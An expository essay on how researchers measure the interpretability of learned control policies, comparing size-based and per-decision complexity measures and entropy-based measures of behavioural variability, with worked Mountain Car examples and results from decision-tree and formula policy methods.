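# Model complexity and behavioural variability as measures of learned control policies

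## Control policies and what their complexity is meant to tell us

A control policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes to the action it takes. The agent might be a walking robot, a program that plays a video game or the controller of a heating system. Engineers can write such rules by hand, but in reinforcement learning a training algorithm finds them. The agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and the algorithm adjusts the rule so that the agent collects more reward over time.

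A high reward does not show whether a person can understand what a policy will do, or whether the policy will keep working when conditions differ from those of training. Finding out either takes time and money, so researchers often judge policies by quickly computed measures: how many parameters the policy has, how much of it each decision uses, and how much its actions vary while it runs. They disagree about which of these measures are reliable.

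Gymnasium's *Mountain Car*, a small benchmark task, illustrates every part of the problem. A car starts in a valley and must reach a flag on top of the right-hand hill. At each time step, the policy receives the car's position and velocity and outputs one of three actions (push left, no push, or push right). The engine changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, so the car cannot drive straight up the slope and has to rock back and forth to gain speed. One run of the task is an episode, which ends when the car reaches position 0.5 or after 200 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, and the return is the total reward over the episode. A car that arrives after 120 steps therefore has a return of −120, and one that never arrives has a return of −200.

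Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function that gives the next state, and a reward function. A policy $\pi$ is a function from $S$ to $A$ or, if it is stochastic, from $S$ to probability distributions over $A$. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Many algorithms multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that near rewards count more than distant ones.

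### Trees and networks

The same policy can take very different forms. In a decision-tree policy, each internal node compares one feature of the state with a cutoff and sends the state down one of two branches, and each leaf holds an action. "If the velocity is above zero, push right; otherwise push left" is a complete tree for Mountain Car, with one test and two leaves. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) prints in full a linear policy for the same task. That policy uses nine numbers to compute three weighted sums of position and velocity, one per action, and takes the action with the largest sum.

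Most reinforcement learning on harder tasks uses neural networks, which stack layers of weighted sums with a simple non-linear function between them. Even a modest Mountain Car policy, with two hidden layers of 64 units each, would have 4,547 parameters. Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, put the usual range at thousands to millions of parameters that interact in complex, non-linear ways. These interactions make a network harder to understand than the number of parameters alone does. In a tree, a person can trace any leaf back to the root and list the conditions under which the policy takes that action. In a network, most parameters play some part in most decisions, and the effect of one weight depends on the values of the others, so a reader usually can't isolate one part and say when it applies. Topin and colleagues conclude that a policy can't be deployed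 under strict regulatory or safety constraints unless a human operator has a way to inspect it.

One remedy is distillation, which trains a simpler policy to imitate the complex one. But Topin and colleagues point out that a decision tree fitted to a network's behaviour can perform arbitrarily worse than the network, and can also be large because it copies intricacies that the task doesn't require.

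### What it would take to understand a policy

"Interpretable" has no agreed technical meaning, and Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that writers often mean different things by it. The strictest meaning he identified is simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. He distinguished this from decomposability, where each part of the model has an intuitive meaning, and from understanding the training algorithm.

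Lipton then distinguished two senses of simulatability, one concerning the size of the whole model and the other the computation behind a single output. In a decision tree, the total number of nodes may grow much faster than the path from the root to a leaf. A balanced tree of depth 3 holds 7 tests and uses 3 of them for any one decision; at depth 10 it holds 1,023 tests and uses 10. A person can follow ten comparisons by hand, but reading a thousand and keeping an overview of them is much harder. Lipton was writing about supervised learning, where a model labels separate examples, and he deliberately set reinforcement learning aside. Kohler and colleagues applied both senses to policies: how hard it is for a person to reproduce the computation from a state to an action, and how hard it is to read the entire policy.

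The definition's weakness is the word "reasonable", which Lipton conceded is subjective, though he thought the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He concluded, inconveniently for much later work, that no family of models is interpretable by nature and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still takes its definition of simulatability from Lipton, and treats a cap on the depth of a decision tree as enough to ensure it. The cap limits both the size of the tree and the computation per prediction, since a tree of depth $d$ has at most $2^d-1$ tests and uses at most $d$ of them, but it does not establish the depth at which real readers start to fail.

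Finding that out requires testing people, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring simulatability. An earlier study that it describes had people estimate the output of a linear model and recorded how far their estimates fell from the true value. The paper's own survey used multiple-choice questions about the output of a formula and counted the correct answers. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

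### What it means for a policy to be robust

Robustness is how little return a policy loses under a stated change. The statement of the change belongs to the definition: a policy that tolerates noisy sensors may still fail when the car is heavier. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a clean version for sensor noise. They work with costs instead of rewards, so higher is worse. If $J^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted cost of policy $\pi$ when it observes the state exactly, and $J^{\pi,\epsilon}$ the cost when random noise $\epsilon$ corrupts the observation, then the excess risk under noise and its rate are

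$$\mathcal{R}^{\pi} = J^{\pi,\epsilon} - J^{\pi}, \qquad \mathring{\mathcal{R}}^{\pi} = \frac{J^{\pi,\epsilon} - J^{\pi}}{J^{\pi}}.$$

A policy whose cost rises from 200 to 250 has an excess risk of 50 and a rate of 0.25. Another whose cost rises from 40 to 60 has a lower excess risk, 20, but a higher rate, 0.5, so the two measures can rank policies differently.

Neither number means much without the policy's return before noise is added. A policy that never gets the Mountain Car to the flag already collects −200, the lowest possible return, so noise cannot lower its return further and the formula would make the policy look perfectly robust.

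Robust reinforcement learning also uses a harsher definition, in which a policy's score is its worst performance over a set of possible dynamics close to those it trained on. This guards against unfavourable dynamics, but someone has to choose the set, and a policy that is safe over a wide set may be needlessly cautious in ordinary conditions.

### Why researchers use proxies, and what a proxy has to do

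Interpretability and robustness both take considerable resources to measure directly. Studies with people take time, need a varied group of subjects and raise ethical questions, as Kohler and colleagues observe. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that the necessary approvals may be beyond a machine-learning researcher's resources. The results also hold only for the users and application studied. Measuring robustness takes a great deal of computing. To study one kind of noise with one training algorithm, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues trained fifty models, ten at each of five settings, and then had to run them again under noise. Testing a different perturbation requires another round of runs.

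Formal verification seems to avoid some of these problems. A solver searches a given range of states for one in which the policy would output an action in a given range, without running the policy. For a simulated lunar lander, one might ask whether the policy pushes downwards in any state close to the ground. If the solver proves that it never does, that mistake cannot happen. Kohler and colleagues, who tried this on small networks, cite theoretical work according to which the computation needed for such proofs grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They also say that designing queries to cover all the risks is an open problem, and they used 500 random queries per task instead.

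Researchers therefore use proxies, which are easy to compute and stand in for quantities that are hard to measure. Some are static measures, such as the number of nodes, leaves or parameters, which can be found without running the policy. Others are dynamic measures, such as the average number of tests per decision, which depend on the situations that arise when the policy runs. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of models in question, and they saw deciding which proxies to use as the main difficulty.

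A proxy can be useful even if its absolute values are wrong, but it must rank the policies correctly. It might fail to do so in three situations.

Complexity is easiest to compare between policies of the same type. If two trees for the same task differ only in size, most people will plausibly find the smaller one easier to read, and several groups compare their trees by node count on this assumption. Lipton's distinction still applies, however, because computing one action does not involve every node, so node count is a poor measure of how much work a single decision takes.

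Comparing policies of different types is harder because the units differ. A node in a tree is a single comparison, while a parameter in a network is one term in a sum, and no fixed rate is known for converting one to the other. Running time can be measured for both, but it depends on the software. Kohler and colleagues criticise a comparison of inference speed between networks and logic rules because one policy may use fast array operations or a graphics processor while the other runs line by line. They also object to comparing verification times for trees and networks, because the two tasks need different solvers.

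A proxy faces its most demanding use when training optimises for it. A measure can track understanding well among existing policies but stop doing so once an algorithm searches for policies that score well on it, so ranking existing policies correctly is not enough to show that it makes a good training target. In an extreme case from Mountain Car, a tree with a single leaf, "no push", has no tests and never changes its action. It is smaller and steadier than every working controller, but it never reaches the flag. Designers can exclude this solution by requiring a minimum return, but milder versions of the problem remain. For instance, a limit on the number of tests can lead the algorithm to make each test more complicated.

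### Entropy and the kinds of variability

Size has an obvious meaning, more or less. Behavioural variability needs more care, and the standard tool for it is entropy, the average number of bits needed to state an uncertain outcome. If action $a$ occurs with frequency $p(a)$, the entropy of the actions is

$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log_2 p(a).$$

The entropy of the actions is zero when the policy always takes the same action, 1 bit when it takes two actions equally often, and about 1.58 bits when it takes three actions equally often, which is the maximum for Mountain Car. The formula uses only how often each action occurs, so it gives the same result for a policy that pushes left fifty times and then right fifty times as for one that alternates between left and right at every step.

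The entropy of an action given the previous action, written $H(A_t \mid A_{t-1})$, takes order into account. The calculation finds the entropy of the actions that follow a "left", does the same for every other action, and averages the results, weighted by how often each preceding action occurs. A low value means that the next action is easy to predict from the last one. Other measures score the whole sequence of actions at once.

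All this concerns variation within an episode. Researchers also use the word for at least two other things. A policy's behaviour can vary between episodes because the task starts from a different state or because chance affects what happens during the episode. A training algorithm can also produce different policies each time it runs because it starts from different random numbers.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of metrics for variation between training runs and between repeated runs of one fixed policy. The metrics measure spread by the interquartile range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and risk by the average of the worst outcomes. Among the algorithms tested, the best by median performance were not always the most reliable. The "across time" axis refers to training time, so it captures jumps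 in performance while the algorithm is still learning, not changes in action within an episode. Because every metric is based on performance, two controllers that always bring the car to the flag at step 120 would get identical scores even if one pushed smoothly and the other switched rapidly between left and right.

Variation between training runs can obscure the difference a researcher is trying to measure. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of policies that can abstain from acting, reports three training runs for each of two reward objectives and scores the resulting behaviour by a measure called the dependence gap. Under one objective the three runs gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110; under the other, +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.06, while the runs under the first objective alone span 0.18 and differ in sign. Three runs are few, but they show that a comparison based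 on one run of each could have found that either objective had the larger gap. The same caution applies to a claim that small policies behave more steadily, if it rests on one small policy and one large one.

### Two controllers compared

A worked example on Mountain Car shows that a controller's size need not match the variability of its behaviour. Both controllers start with the car at rest at position −0.52, slightly right of the valley's lowest point, and run for 12 steps.

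Controller A has a single test. It pushes left if the velocity is above zero and right otherwise. The car starts at rest, so the first push is to the right. The car is then moving right, so the second push is to the left. That push, helped slightly by the slope, brings the velocity just below zero, so the third push is to the right. The actions alternate between right and left through all 12 steps.

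Controller B is a balanced tree with 7 tests and 8 leaves, so each decision uses 3 tests. It outputs "no push" ten times while the car rolls slowly back towards the bottom. At step 11 the leftward speed has passed 0.00023 per step, which changes the result of one test, and the controller outputs "right" once. At step 12 it outputs "no push" again.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, leaves, nodes | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 15 |
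| Tests used per decision | 1 | 3 |
| Changes of action | 11 of 11 transitions | 2 of 11 transitions |
| Entropy of the actions | 1 bit | about 0.41 bits |
| Entropy given the previous action | 0 bits | about 0.43 bits |

A pushes right six times and left six times, so its entropy is exactly 1 bit. B has eleven "no push" actions and one "right", so its entropy is $-\tfrac{11}{12}\log_2\tfrac{11}{12}-\tfrac{1}{12}\log_2\tfrac{1}{12}\approx 0.41$ bits. Given the previous action, A's conditional entropy is 0 because its pushes always alternate. For B, ten of the eleven transitions start from "no push". Nine of those lead to another "no push" and one leads to "right", which gives 0.47 bits. The single transition from "right" contributes nothing, so B's conditional entropy is the weighted average $\tfrac{10}{11}\times 0.47\approx 0.43$ bits.

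(It may look odd that knowing the previous action seems to raise B's entropy from 0.41 to 0.43, since extra knowledge can never do that. The first step has no predecessor and drops out of the second calculation. Over the remaining eleven steps, the plain entropy is 0.44.)

A is the simpler policy by both static counts and by tests per decision. It also changes its action at every opportunity, and its actions have more than twice the entropy of B's. By the measure in the last row of the table, however, B is more variable. Both results are correct. Someone worried about wear on a motor would count the changes of action and prefer B. Someone who has to predict the next action from the last one would prefer A, because its actions follow a completely regular pattern, whereas B's one push can't be predicted from the record of its actions. Both controllers are deterministic, so a person who knows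 the position, the velocity and the tree can predict every action of either.

Swapping the two leaves of A changes its behaviour without changing its size. The edited tree still has three nodes and one test, but it now pushes in the direction in which the car is already moving. From the same start, it pushes left at all 12 steps, with no changes of action and an entropy of zero. Unlike the original, it builds up the swing that the task requires. The number of action changes also depends on the starting position, which Gymnasium draws at random between −0.6 and −0.4. If the original A starts at −0.4, it pushes right, then left, then right for the remaining ten steps. That makes 2 changes in 11 transitions and an entropy of about 0.41 bits, the same figures as for B.

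## The view that a smaller policy is easier to understand

Researchers who want a readable policy usually start by counting its parts. To predict what a policy will do, a reader has to keep its rules in mind, and people can hold only a few things in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the number at "seven, plus or minus two" in a 1956 paper that *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making* (2026) still cites. By that estimate, a reader might just manage to keep track of a tree with seven tests, but not one with seven hundred.

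*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) cites some earlier support for the view that smaller policies are easier to understand. In the 1980s, Donald Michie described how chess experts had trouble following a program that explained itself in full with a complex decision tree. Ross Quinlan argued in 1987 that people can't work with huge trees until someone simplifies them, and Tania Lombrozo found in 2007 that people prefer simpler explanations, other things being equal. The chess case is the most relevant, because a chess program is a policy and the experts knew the game well. Lombrozo's result concerns preference, and people can prefer an explanation they can't use.

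A reader who can understand the whole policy can also change it. Roth and colleagues imagine a household robot whose owner goes on a diet. With a readable policy, the owner could edit the one rule about food in the robot's settings instead of waiting for the robot to relearn it. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained a network to play a toy version of Pong and extracted a tree with 31 nodes that also played perfectly in tests. Using a solver, they then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree makes the paddle oscillate and possibly miss, a fault the original network did not have. They found the region of states where the tree chose a bad action, added one test at the top, and proved that the repaired controller never loses the toy game. It is not obvious where someone could make a repair like that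 in a network's weights.

Size can also be measured exactly. Everyone who counts the nodes of a tree gets the same number, whereas return varies from one set of episodes to the next and the result of a reading test depends on who takes it. Counting nodes doesn't require running the policy or testing readers, so a training algorithm can check the size at every step and prevent it from increasing.

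### Counting nodes, predicates and symbols

A binary tree with $L$ leaves has $L-1$ tests and $2L-1$ nodes in all, so any one of these counts determines the other two. Trees with the same number of leaves can still differ in depth. With eight leaves, a balanced tree has depth 3 and a chain has depth 7.

Papers differ on what counts as a node. Bastani and colleagues count both tests and leaves, so their three-node controller for cart-pole (the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart) has a single test. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, count only the tests in their tree of 7 decision nodes. A "seven-node" tree can therefore have three tests in one paper and seven in another.

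Some policies are lists of rules instead of trees. *BASIL* (Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar, 2025) uses an ordered list in which each rule joins one or more predicates with "and". A predicate is a comparison such as "velocity > 0". The policy takes the action of the first rule whose predicates all hold, or a default action if no rule applies. The complexity of the list is its total number of predicates, $\sum_i m_i$, where $m_i$ is the number in rule $i$.

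Formulas also require a choice of how to weight each symbol, because some symbols are harder to read than others. Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, took their weights from Eureqa, a commercial program that fits formulas to data. Variables, constants, additions, subtractions and multiplications each have a weight of 1, and divisions have a weight of 2. The logical operators "and" and "or", the absolute value and the hyperbolic tangent each have a weight of 4, and an "if" has a weight of 5. The complexity of a formula is the sum of the weights of all its symbols.

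A recent formula shows how the count works. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents DeRAN, a method for controlling mobile networks, which produces one formula for each class of traffic. For traffic that can't tolerate delay, the formula amounts to

$$z = 1.26\,u^2 + 0.62\,uv + 1.74\,u - 0.74\,w,$$

where $u$ stands for the strain on that traffic, $v$ for load and $w$ for channel quality. With the square written as a product, the formula has 4 constants, 6 occurrences of variables, 6 multiplications and 3 additions or subtractions. On Hein and colleagues' weights it scores 19. Taking out the common factor gives

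$$z = u\,(1.26\,u + 0.62\,v + 1.74) - 0.74\,w,$$

which computes exactly the same thing and scores 15. The count is exact for a given way of writing a policy, but the same behaviour can have several scores. Hein and colleagues' algorithm removes some of this slack automatically, for example by replacing the sum of two constants with a single constant.

On the same scale, Hein and colleagues calculated that their Mountain Car network, with two hidden layers of 10 units, would score 1,581 if written out as a formula. A network of that shape has only about 151 weights and biases. Much of the difference arises because a formula written as a tree can't store intermediate results, so it has to repeat the whole first layer for each unit in the second. How much bigger a network looks than a formula therefore depends heavily on what is counted.

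### Imitation with a cap on size

Training algorithms do not produce small policies unless something restricts their size. When *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves, even the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task needs.

One approach is to distil a network into a tree of limited size. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, became the standard version. It runs the current policy (at first, the network itself) and records the states it meets, together with the action the network would take in each. It adds these to a growing data set, fits a new tree, and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree of the series. An earlier algorithm, DAGGER, already worked this way but treated every state as equally important. VIPER resamples the data so that each state appears in proportion to

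$$\tilde\ell(s) = V^{*}(s) - \min_a Q^{*}(s,a).$$

Here $V^{*}(s)$ is the network's estimate of the return from state $s$, and $Q^{*}(s,a)$ is its estimate of the return if action $a$ is taken first. For the worst possible action, the difference between them is the return lost by taking it. If the worst action lowers the return by 50 in one state and by 1 in another, the first state is fifty times as likely to enter the training set, so the tree uses more of its tests on states where a mistake greatly reduces the return.

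On Atari Pong, where a perfect score is 21, VIPER needed 769 nodes to play perfectly and DAGGER needed 7,967. For a score of 20, they needed 127 and 3,459. Raising the score from 20 to 21 made the VIPER tree about six times as large, so the size of a "good" policy has to be reported with its score. VIPER's advantage also seems to shrink in small trees, where *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that plain distillation performs about as well.

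A more basic problem with imitation under a tight cap is that the tree uses up tests copying the teacher in states that a small tree would never reach. Vos and Verwer demonstrated this on FrozenLake, in which an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes. They gave VIPER an exact optimal policy as its teacher instead of a network. On a 12×12 grid, the resulting tree of depth 3 used leaves on the right-hand side, which the teacher often visited and the tree did not, so it had too few left to avoid holes on its own route.

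### Searching under a hard limit

Vos and Verwer therefore dropped the teacher and searched for the best tree of a given depth. Their method, OMDT, writes the task and the tree as one optimisation problem with linear constraints, in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The central part is

$$\max \sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\sum_{s'} P_{s,s',a}R_{s,s',a}$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_{s,a} - \gamma\sum_{s',a} P_{s',s,a}\,x_{s',a} = p_0(s), \qquad x_{s,a} \le \frac{\pi_{s,a}}{1-\gamma}.$$

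The variable $x_{s,a}$ is a discounted count of how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. $P$ gives the transition probabilities, $R$ the rewards and $p_0$ the probability of starting in each state. The equation requires the agent to leave each state as often as it starts or arrives there. In the inequality, $\pi_{s,a}$ is 1 if the tree chooses $a$ in $s$ and 0 otherwise, so every action the tree doesn't choose has a count of zero. Further constraints give each test one feature and one cutoff, and each leaf one action. A solver looks for the tree with the highest return and, given enough time, proves that no other tree within the limit does better.

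Vos and Verwer limited the trees to depth 3, which allows at most seven tests and eight leaves. With this limit, OMDT came close to the best possible return on 8 of 13 benchmark tasks. In one of them, a robot crosses a 5×5×5 grid where every cell has some chance of destroying it. The tree with seven tests performed as well as the optimal policy, whereas dtcontrol, a tool that copies an optimal policy exactly into a tree, needed 68 tests.

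On the other five tasks, the trees scored between 0.43 and 0.70, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the optimum. The size limit does not explain all of this shortfall, because the solver reached its two-hour time limit on all five tasks without finding the best small tree in at least one case. On noughts and crosses, OMDT's tree scored 0.43, while VIPER found a depth-3 tree that scored 0.80.

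OMDT also needs a complete description of the task, including every transition probability, and the number of constraints grows with the number of states. The largest of the 13 tasks had 2,424 states. Later work scales better. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) searches for nearly optimal trees of minimal depth and reports outperforming a mixed-integer solver by orders of magnitude. *SPOT* (2025) addresses the same problem by improving the policy in rounds and ruling out whole groups of trees at a time.

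Hard limits are still used for other kinds of policy too. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) learns scheduling policies as short programs and caps the programs' depth at 4.

### Charging for each predicate

A softer method is to let the policy grow but make it pay. Shahnazari and colleagues evolve their rule lists from a random population of 200, keeping and recombining the lists with the highest fitness:

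$$\text{Fitness}(\pi) = \text{mean return} - \lambda \sum_i m_i.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ is the penalty for each predicate, in units of return, so its effect depends on the task's maximum return. A penalty of 1 is trivial in CartPole, where the maximum is 500, but in FrozenLake, where the maximum is 1, it would make an empty list the best policy available.

On CartPole, the search found a list containing one rule with two predicates: push right if the pole's angle is above −0.02 and its angular velocity is above −0.30, and otherwise push left. The list earned the maximum score of 500. It is about as small as a working controller can be, yet Shahnazari and colleagues misdescribe it. They say the rule applies when the angular velocity is positive, but with a cutoff of −0.30 it also applies when the pole is swinging slowly the other way.

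Their Mountain Car list has five rules and seven predicates, and most of it does nothing:

1. If the velocity is above 0, push right.
2. If the position is between 0.30 and 0.60 and the velocity is above −0.07, push left.
3. If the position is above 0.30, push right.
4. If the position is below 0.60, push left.
5. If the velocity is above −0.03, push right.

The fifth rule can never apply, because a car that got past rules 3 and 4 would have to be neither above 0.30 nor below 0.60, which is impossible. Before the car reaches the flag, the third rule applies only if the car is moving left at its top speed of 0.07 high on the right-hand slope, where it has no room to reach that speed. In every other case, a car that isn't moving right gets a push to the left. The rule count therefore suggests a policy seven times as complicated as the single test the list reduces to, "right if the velocity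 is above zero, otherwise left", which pushes the car in its direction of motion.

The surplus remained, although removing it would have raised fitness with no drawback. The penalty favours a shorter list only if the search tries one, and this search converged after seven generations. The list for Acrobot, a task about swinging up a two-part pendulum, contains the same predicate twice in one rule, and the count of seven includes both.

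### Growing only when it pays

Roth and colleagues start from the other end, with a tree that is a single leaf. Each leaf keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the future reward from each action, along with the estimates it would have on either side of various possible splits. After every step the algorithm calculates how much the best split would add:

$$\Delta Q = V\Big[v_l\big(\max_a Q_l(a) - Q(a_t)\big) + v_r\big(\max_a Q_r(a) - Q(a_t)\big)\Big].$$

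The subscripts $l$ and $r$ mark the two sides of the split, $a_t$ is the action just taken, $v_l$ and $v_r$ are how often the agent lands on each side, and $V$ reflects how often it reaches the leaf. A split that would greatly improve the policy in a rarely visited part of the task is therefore given little weight.

The leaf splits only if $\Delta Q$ exceeds a threshold. Each time it doesn't, the threshold is multiplied by 0.9999, which halves it in about 6,900 steps. After each split the threshold resets to its starting value, which gives the tree time to learn the effect of that split before it adds another.

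Roth and colleagues compared Conservative Q-Improvement with Larry Pyeatt's older method on a task where a robot drives around obstacles to a goal. Pyeatt's method splits a leaf when its reward estimates look like a mixture of two different situations, whether or not the split would improve the policy. Over ten runs, its trees averaged 194 nodes and a return of −75.7. Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for return, averaged 20 nodes and −18.6. Tuned for size, it produced 7 nodes every time, with an average return of −27.2. Nine of those ten runs did about as well as the larger trees, and one failed badly. When Roth and colleagues forced Pyeatt's method down to about 20 nodes, its return fell to about −103, so the gain came from better splits rather than smaller size.

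The fixed size of 7 probably results from how slowly the threshold fell. In those runs it started at ten million, and at the stated rate it takes about 138,000 steps to fall to 10. If useful splits were worth about 10, the tree had time for three splits in 500,000 training steps, which gives it 7 nodes. At this setting the growth rule works much like a hard limit on size. With a starting threshold above a hundred million, the tree could not split often enough and the return collapsed.

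### How small good policies can be

Vos and Verwer (2024) give a useful baseline in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, DTPO, needs no teacher and no description of the task. It runs a tree, works out which actions did better than expected, shifts the action probabilities toward them and fits a new tree to those probabilities. Vos and Verwer trained trees of different sizes with DTPO and VIPER to find the size at which performance levelled off. The table combines their figures with those from other papers, converted into numbers of tests.

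| Task | Size as published | Tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, 200 steps | 3 nodes | 1 | Bastani and colleagues |
| CartPole, 500 steps | 1 rule, 2 predicates | 2 | Shahnazari and colleagues |
| CartPole, 500 steps | 4 leaves | 3 | Vos and Verwer |
| Robot navigation | 7 nodes | 3 | Roth and colleagues |
| FrozenLake, 4×4 | 8 leaves | 7 | Vos and Verwer |
| Pendulum, two actions | 16 leaves | 15 | Vos and Verwer |
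| CartPoleSwingup | 64 leaves, or at least 128 | 63, or at least 127 | Vos and Verwer |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | 384 | Bastani and colleagues |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 nodes | 4,878 | Bastani and colleagues |

In CartPoleSwingup, the pole starts hanging down, so the controller has to swing it up before balancing it. One paper gives two figures for the number of leaves a decision tree needs for near-optimal performance on this task, 64 in the text and at least 128 in a graph caption. The safest reading is that 64 leaves get close and that performance may still improve up to 128.

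The figures from 2024 are also the best of six training runs at each size, so they show that a good tree of that size exists, but not that training will usually find one. In a separate comparison with a limit of 16 leaves, DTPO's average return on Pendulum was −628 and VIPER's was −207, against about −150 for the networks.

Tree size increases steeply with the difficulty of the task. For half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree needed nearly five thousand tests and still scored slightly lower than the network it imitated (4,014 against 4,189). This is partly because the runner's actions are continuous forces, and a tree with a fixed action in each leaf needs many steps to approximate a smooth curve.

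Formulas can perform well while staying small. On Mountain Car, Hein and colleagues found that even the formula "action = velocity", with a complexity of 1, gets the car up the hill. Their formulas with a complexity of 5 or more had a median penalty of 41.8 in the learned simulation, against 41.0 for the network, which had a complexity of 1,581. On cart-pole, a formula with a complexity of 13 came within about 0.4 of the network's penalty of 27.1. Nadizar, Medvet and Wilson (2024), in *Naturally Interpretable Control Policies via Graph-based Genetic Programming*, extended this to eight continuous robot-control tasks. Their evolved programs tended to stay small even when they performed competitively with standard reinforcement learning.

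Later results are harder to place on the table because they are often ratios. On a task with 1.5 million states, Andriushchenko and colleagues shrank an existing tree by 90% and gave up only 1% of the optimal performance. That is a strong result for anyone who has to store or verify the tree, but whether a person can read the smaller tree depends on the size of the original, since cutting 90% of a 10,000-node tree still leaves 1,000 nodes. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method, DeRAN, earns 1.09 times the reward of SYMBXRL with 3.7 times fewer nodes, and 1.65 times the reward of Metis at 9.5 times lower complexity. Because Metis produces trees and DeRAN produces formulas, the second complexity ratio also depends on how a node in a tree compares with a node in a formula.

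### What supporters concede

People who use these measures are fairly open about their limits. Roth and colleagues say they assume that smaller trees are more interpretable. Vos and Verwer call the size at which a tree stops being interpretable "debatable". *Scheduling That Speaks* took its depth of 4 from earlier work and suggests varying the depth with the complexity of the task. That is sensible engineering, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from memory, because a reader's memory doesn't grow with the complexity of the task.

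Hein and colleagues give a hyperbolic tangent four times the weight of a plus sign, which implies that some symbols are harder to understand than others, a difference that a plain count misses. They let the experts who will receive the policy set the weights in advance, according to what those experts find readable. The score then suits its readers better, but the same policy can score differently for different groups of experts.

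Trees of the same size may not be equally hard to understand, even when every node uses the same kind of test. Vos and Verwer's four-leaf CartPole tree has two nearly identical halves, so they could read them together as one rule: if the pole is leaning and turning to the same side, push towards that side. Their CartPoleSwingup tree had a size of 29 after they merged redundant leaves, and they concede that it may be too large to interpret completely. They could still explain what it does when the cart is far to the left or far to the right, because those two branches mirror each other. A tree of the same size without that symmetry would get the same score, but the reader would have much more to learn.

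Kohler and colleagues reject node counts for comparing different types of policy, and few supporters of static measures defend that use. Supporters claim only that when two policies of the same type perform equally well, the smaller one is probably easier for a person to understand.

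## The view that what counts is the work done at each decision

Lipton pointed out that a person can follow one decision in a tree without reading the rest of it. Some researchers therefore measure a policy's complexity by the work a typical decision takes instead of by the policy's size. Kohler and colleagues criticise several studies for ranking tree policies by their number of nodes.

The choice of measure also affects which trees a training algorithm selects. A branch for a rare emergency adds as much to a penalty on total size as a branch that the policy uses at every step, but it adds almost nothing to a penalty on work per decision.

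### Average decision path length

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, measured trees by their average decision path length, which is the mean number of tests needed to reach an output. For a tree $T$ and a reference set of $N$ states $x_1,\dots,x_N$,

$$\mathrm{APL}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{PathLength}(T,x_n) = \sum_{\ell} f_\ell\, d_\ell,$$

where $d_\ell$ is the number of tests above leaf $\ell$ and $f_\ell$ is the share of the states that end there. Wu and colleagues worked on supervised learning and took the reference set from their training examples. For a policy, the natural reference set is the states it meets while running, which makes this a dynamic measure.

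Suppose a chain of seven tests keeps a small drone level. The first test checks whether the drone is already almost level, and each later test covers a larger tilt. The eight leaves lie 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7 tests from the root. The shares below are invented for illustration.

| Leaf | Tests to reach it | Share of steps in still air | Share of steps in gusty wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 10% |
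| 2 | 2 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 4% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 6 | 6 | 2% | 10% |
| 7 | 7 | 1% | 20% |
| 8 | 7 | 1% | 20% |
| **Average path length** | | **1.82** | **4.90** |

A balanced tree with the same eight leaves needs 3 tests with or without wind. The chain is therefore easier to follow in still air and harder to follow in wind, although both trees have 15 nodes. Average path length depends on the states used to calculate it, so it means little unless the author says where those states came from.

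A yes-or-no test gives at most one bit of information, so the average path length cannot fall below the entropy of the leaf reached. In still air that entropy is about 1.78 bits, and the chain's average of 1.82 tests is close to this lower bound. In gusty wind the entropy is about 2.92 bits, and the balanced tree is close to the bound. When situations are more varied, even the best-arranged tree needs more tests per decision.

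Wu and colleagues used the measure to train neural networks, which have no decision paths of their own. They fitted a tree to the network's outputs and added the tree's average path length to the training objective as a penalty. Fitting a tree is not a smooth operation, so they trained a second, small network to predict the path length from the first network's weights so that they could use gradient descent. On an artificial task, the penalised network scored about 0.9 (on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) with an average path length of 10. Networks with ordinary penalties on their weights reached that score only with path lengths above 25.

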